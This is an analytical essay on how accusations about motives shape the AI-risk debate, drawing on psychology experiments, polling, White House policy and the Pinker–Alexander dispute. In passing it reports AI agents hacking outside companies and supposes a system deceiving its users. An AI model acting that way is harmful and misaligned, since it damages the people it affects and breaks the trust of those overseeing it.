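|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% |

The example leaves out several things, including the possibility that her original 10% came partly from the same researcher, or from friends of his with the same motive. If so, she would have to revise that figure too, and could end up below 10%.

She has probably heard other warnings. If a second researcher were equally reliable and had reached his conclusion independently, the two warnings together would raise her estimate to 64%, and discrediting one of them would bring it back to 31%. But if the second researcher had only repeated what the first told him, his warning would have added nothing, and discrediting the first would discredit both. This is why shared funding and friendships matter even when everyone is sincere.

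The "four times" is also a guess. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather over many years, but nobody has a record of how often warnings of human extinction come true. A real researcher would also give reasons, which the listener could assess separately. Finally, a probability alone doesn't determine what to do. Many people would give up a great deal to avoid a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the listener might still favour strict rules even if the accuser completely discredited the researcher.

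### The same test for accelerationists

Accelerationists face accusations of greed and contempt for humanity. Suppose the same listener, again starting with a 10% estimate of the danger, hears an investor say that AI is safe. She thinks he is four times as likely to say this if it's true as if it's false, so her estimate should fall to about 3%. If she then learns that he would have said it either way to protect his shares, her estimate should return to 10%. It should go no higher, because an investor's greed isn't evidence of danger, just as an advocate's ideology isn't evidence of safety.

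Andreessen's stakes in AI start-ups are a reason to give his assurances less weight than those of someone with nothing to gain. But his arguments about lost lives and protected banks don't depend on his shares, and anyone can check them. A fair check would also include the cases he leaves out, such as rules that made a product safer without creating a cartel.

Contempt for humanity is a different problem because it can change what someone means by a good outcome. When someone with no special loyalty to biological life, such as a founder of e/acc, says that AI will turn out well, listeners need to know whether "well" includes any people. The same is true of an AI-risk advocate who hopes for a posthuman future. These values wouldn't make either person's measurements of an AI system wrong, but they would be a strong reason not to let either decide alone what the system may do.

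### Can all the accusations be true of one person?

Some of the accusations against AI-risk advocates contradict each other. Others only seem to, and one person could fit both.

| Two accusations | Could both be true of one person? |
|---|---|
| Thinks every birth is a harm, and wants to fill space with happy people | No. Each new life would be a harm on the first view and a gain on the second |
| Thinks every birth is a harm, and is devoted to people in the future | Yes, if the devotion consists of wanting to prevent their suffering |
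| Wants AI to replace humanity, and wants to end industrial technology | No. The replacements would need industry to build and run them |
| Hopes to profit from AI, and wants to ban it for good | Hardly. A ban would destroy most of the profit |
| Hopes to profit from AI, and wants rules that slow it down | Yes, if the rules do more harm to competitors |
| Wants an elite to rule, and wants any of the other things | Yes. An elite could pursue almost any aim |

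An investor who owns AI shares can also campaign for a ban that would make those shares less valuable, but greed would then be a poor explanation of the campaign.

A movement with thousands of members may well include an anti-natalist, an investor who wants to shut out rivals and a utilitarian who would hand the world to machines. An accuser who finds all three has not contradicted himself, as he might if he attributed their views to one person. But he has to say who holds which view and how much influence they have, because the anti-natalist's diary isn't evidence against the investor. If he says the movement as a whole wants something, he needs to show that most of its members or its leaders do.

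People with opposite aims can also support the same policy. A degrowth economist, a longtermist and a father worried about his children might all sign a petition to pause AI, and you couldn't tell their motives from their signatures. An accuser can exploit this by changing the charge whenever the evidence contradicts it. If he says that effective altruists want fewer people, and is told that they buy bed nets to save small children, he may reply that they really want power. That might be true, but it is a new accusation and needs its own evidence.

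## What have these accusations done to the debate?

Someone who attacks a speaker's motives usually hopes the audience will stop believing the speaker. Psychologists have tested whether this works, though their experiments covered topics such as foot powder and party politics, not AI.

### Attacks on motives in experiments

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The students rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each claim on a six-point scale. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. Barnes and colleagues chose invented or obscure claims so that nobody would already have an opinion.

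Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence of criticism, such as that Martinez's study had no control group or that the maker of the powder had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

The table gives the average drop in support for a claim, in points on the scale. The number in brackets is the effect size, which is the drop divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

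| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The researcher had a financial interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The researcher's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
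| Colleagues thought the researcher sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

A remark about money did about as much damage as a flaw in the study, and any difference was small enough to be chance. Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw to do more damage. Remarks about competence had almost no effect.

The participants weren't necessarily being foolish, since they had only Martinez's word for the claim.

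The experiment is some evidence about the charge that companies warn about AI for profit, but weaker evidence about accusations of ideology, which it did not test. The participants also knew nothing else about the powder and heard no reply from Martinez, whereas most Americans have heard about AI from many people. Finally, Martinez was praising the powder, while the head of an AI company who warns about AI is criticising his own product. A listener who decides that he is greedy may therefore trust the product even less.

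### How opponents explain each other

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why either their own party or the opposing one got into conflicts. On average, people rating their own party put love of its own side (4.47 out of 7) above hatred of the other (3.63). People rating the opposing party put hatred (4.56) above love (3.53).

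Representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians also saw more hatred than love behind the other side's violence. Waytz and colleagues call this a bias, by which they mean a consistent tendency, not a proven error. Nobody measured how much hatred there really was, and people may flatter their own side.

In a further survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so one answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The survey can't show whether the belief about hatred made people unwilling to negotiate or the other way round.

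Waytz and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias among 331 Americans by offering some of them money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Those offered nothing rated the other party 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love, while those offered money rated it 4.35 and 4.70 (effect sizes of 0.49 and 0.56). Those offered money were also slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict (effect size of 0.24). They may have changed their minds about their opponents, or only worked harder to guess which answer would earn the money.

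Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the basic comparison with 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019, and found a large bias both times. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but did not judge their own party's motives any differently.

Accusers in the AI debate allege a desire for power or a smaller population more often than hatred, and the debate isn't a contest between two parties. But the people in it have strong reasons to feel threatened. One side thinks its opponents may get everyone killed, and the other thinks a pause would let millions die of diseases that AI could have cured. If Hughes and Stewart's result applies to them, the most frightened people on each side should be the most inclined to believe the worst of the other side.

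Party loyalty could also matter. In "Party over Policy" (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a welfare plan. When he told them which party supported it, they mostly followed their own party, whether the plan was generous or harsh, and believed they had judged it on its merits. Something similar may have happened with climate change, which Trump listed beside AI as a hoax. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun. Ten years later, the gap between them was more than 30 points.

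### Public opinion before and after September

If voters followed Trump's lead, Republicans should have become less worried about AI than Democrats after mid-September 2026. The two parties had been about equally worried in June 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of Americans in *Politico*'s poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, with 17% calling that outcome almost certain, 20% calling the risk significant and 26% calling it moderate.

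| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Think AI is good enough and want a pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |

The pollsters questioned 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, and Trump posted about the hoax on the 14th. The poll was therefore taken at the very start of the campaign and can't show the campaign's effect. Forlini wrote a week later that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the campaign began, but cited only this poll, and one poll can't show growth.

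Later polls asked different questions. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure can't be compared directly with *Politico*'s 63%, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a risk they consider small.

In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The campaign may have had no effect on this opinion, or it may have reassured about as many people as were alarmed by the news that AI agents had hacked outside companies. Because the question is about daily life, the answers also might not reflect a change in people's fear of extinction.

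*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Concern about the pace was bipartisan, few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Three weeks of mockery had not persuaded most Americans that AI was developing at the right speed.

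In *Politico*'s poll, about half of Americans thought that AI company leaders who warned about AI killing humanity believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, yet 73% were worried about human survival. Many people must therefore both distrust the leaders and fear AI. These views are compatible, because a powerful technology is more frightening when a dishonest company controls it.

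The argument about China seems to divide voters more than whether AI is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *Politico*'s finding that Americans were split on slowing AI down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same week that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

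Pollsters could measure the campaign's effect by showing a random half of their sample the Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post, then asking everyone the same questions about AI rules.

### Policy after the campaign

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

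Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

AI-risk advocates had wanted outside checks on the companies for years. The administration had just attacked them for wanting these checks, and now it was asking for a weak version itself. It was weak because the companies hire the auditors themselves and a voluntary promise carries no penalty of its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported *requiring* companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down.

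The campaign may have helped keep the commitments voluntary, but there are other explanations. Trump had already signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The companies were also moving towards common standards without him. On 15 September The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body.

Forlini reported fears that the attacks on effective altruism would break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. Among voters, that had not happened by the end of September. Only 9% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed independent standards. More than a quarter of American adults are Republicans, so even if every opponent was a Republican, most Republicans were not opposed. Politicians might still split along party lines, since a member of Congress who supports a safety bill now risks being called an "effective altruist".

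### Avoiding the label

Anthropic's leaders were distancing themselves from effective altruism well before the campaign, as Daniela Amodei did in her 2025 remarks to *Wired*. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, which came to light in November 2022, is a more likely reason for this than anything the administration did. Sympathisers had also become careful. In his September letter to Alexander, Pinker said they shared a commitment to effective altruism, "at least" in its "original, lower-case" version.

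The campaign gave people at AI companies another reason to avoid the effective altruist label, which makes their motives harder to check. Ben Goertzel complained that Jacob Coxon hadn't presented himself as a member of the movement. If admitting a connection to effective altruism can harm someone's employer, more people will keep quiet about it, and accusers can then treat their silence as evidence of a plot. A researcher who wants to avoid this could publish a list of past grants, jobs and memberships and let readers decide whether the label applies.

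### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

People who study AI's dangers were accusing each other before the administration began accusing them. Ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, have made the charges of distraction and eugenics against safety researchers, who worry more about extinction. Safety researchers sometimes reply that ethics researchers can't see past present-day politics.

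AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp.

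The connections between the two fields depend on a small number of people. Just 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7%.

Some of this separation is ordinary specialisation. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with other heart surgeons, and this isn't evidence of a dispute with kidney specialists. Roytburg and Miller showed that the pattern was stronger than chance would produce, but that would be true of almost any two specialties. They also found that 51% of the researchers in their network had used terms from both fields, so the camps are less separate than the 83.1% figure alone would indicate.

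Roytburg and Miller suspect that the split stems from the charge of distraction, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on newspaper readers did not support, and from the complaint that ethics researchers make demands too vague for an engineer to carry out. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether either argument keeps researchers apart. They could check whether joint papers became rarer after 2023, when the dispute over extinction reached the front pages, as should have happened if the accusations keep researchers apart.

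Whatever its cause, the split wastes effort. Ethics researchers who work on "transparency" and safety researchers who work on "interpretability" are both trying to find out why an AI system gave the answer it did. A method that exposes a biased loan decision might also expose a system that was deceiving its users, but only if safety researchers hear about it.

### Blaming the warnings for violence

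Some critics hold AI-risk advocates responsible for threats and attacks. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said it had expelled this person and alerted the police. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors said he had been carrying a document about AI and human extinction. Some accelerationists blamed the "doomers". Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words.

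This accusation is about the effects of what people say, so sincerity is no defence against it. If you tell a large audience that a few companies are likely to kill everyone, an unstable listener may decide that violence is justified. Advocates who talk this way have a duty to reject violence clearly and explain why it would fail. PauseAI, for example, condemned the attack on Altman's house.

A warning can be true even if it inspires a crime. According to *Politico*'s figures, well over 150 million American adults see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Accelerationist rhetoric could also inspire violence, since a listener who took Andreessen's comparison of delay to murder literally might feel entitled to use force against people campaigning for a pause.

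### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander admire each other, share many friends and agree about most things. From September to November 2026 they argued in public about AI and about whether Pinker had behaved badly.

Pinker had been criticising AI-risk advocates for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that they start with a few assumptions and build "a chain of abstract reasoning" on them, adding one doubtful step after another. In the same passage he says that they share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Unlike his complaint about their reasoning, the remark about membership concerns the advocates' associates and is no evidence that the doubtful steps are wrong.

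| Date | Writer | About AI | About the person or community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Alexander, on X | Little | Pinker has called advocates "paranoid" and boosted attacks on their "unconventional lifestyles" |
| 26 September | Pinker | Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems, and knowledge requires observation and experiment | Praises Alexander, apologises for any offence and compares the challenge to a duel over honour |
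| 6 October | Alexander | Each generation of AI is more capable, and there is no good reason to expect it to stop at the human level | Calls Pinker stubborn and his public writing "dishonorable" |
| 23 November | Pinker | Attacks the "AI 2027" scenario and Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction | Mocks the forecast, and uses Alexander's taunt "Really? Really?" as a heading |

Alexander began by challenging Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and that bets should be about predictions anyone can check. His objection fits Waytz and colleagues' result, since they paid people for being accurate, while a debate with an audience vote pays the more persuasive speaker. Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back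 to him on a stage and watching him squirm.

In an argument about both Pinker and AI, Alexander lists Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve. One question in the 2022 exchange was whether bigger models would still fail at sums like adding one trophy to two. They soon stopped failing, and by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A forecaster's record is good evidence of how much to trust his next forecast. Calling him dishonourable adds nothing to this evidence, which readers can check without guessing at his motives.

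The record does not refute one part of Pinker's case, his argument that no system can work out how the world behaves without observing it and running experiments. Mathematics needs fewer experiments than any other subject, so a proof about Navier–Stokes is weak evidence against him on this point. Alexander's better reply is that the same models that translate well also write good sonnets and forecast political events well, which suggests a general ability rather than a set of separate skills. The two could make progress by asking how much AI speeds up a field like biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

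The personal side of the quarrel brought it attention. Alexander received many offers from podcasters and debating societies to host the two men, and Pinker's last reply takes about 52 minutes to read. Robbins (2026) looks for the underlying disagreement in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, which is written in Rand's voice, and points out that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Readers who had followed only the insults would probably have guessed that one of them wanted no rules.

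### What AI-risk advocates say about their opponents

AI-risk advocates attribute motives too. Johnston, who blames industry insiders and political groups for much of the backlash, points to long threads "exposing" people who warn about AI and to tabloid articles that look planted. If he is right, readers should know. But an ordinary person who posts such a thread may sincerely dislike regulation, even if an investor shares it.

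The suspicions that mattered most may have been between people who all feared AI. Musk helped start OpenAI after his quarrel with Larry Page. In September 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason they didn't want Musk to have complete control of OpenAI. Musk left its board a few months later and eventually started a rival company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders would handle the technology, left at the end of 2020, and founded Anthropic.

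Some of these suspicions may have been justified. Each also gave someone who feared AI a reason to build it first, and the resulting companies are now racing each other. The slowdown their leaders called for in September would require each company to trust the others to keep to it, or to accept inspectors who could check.
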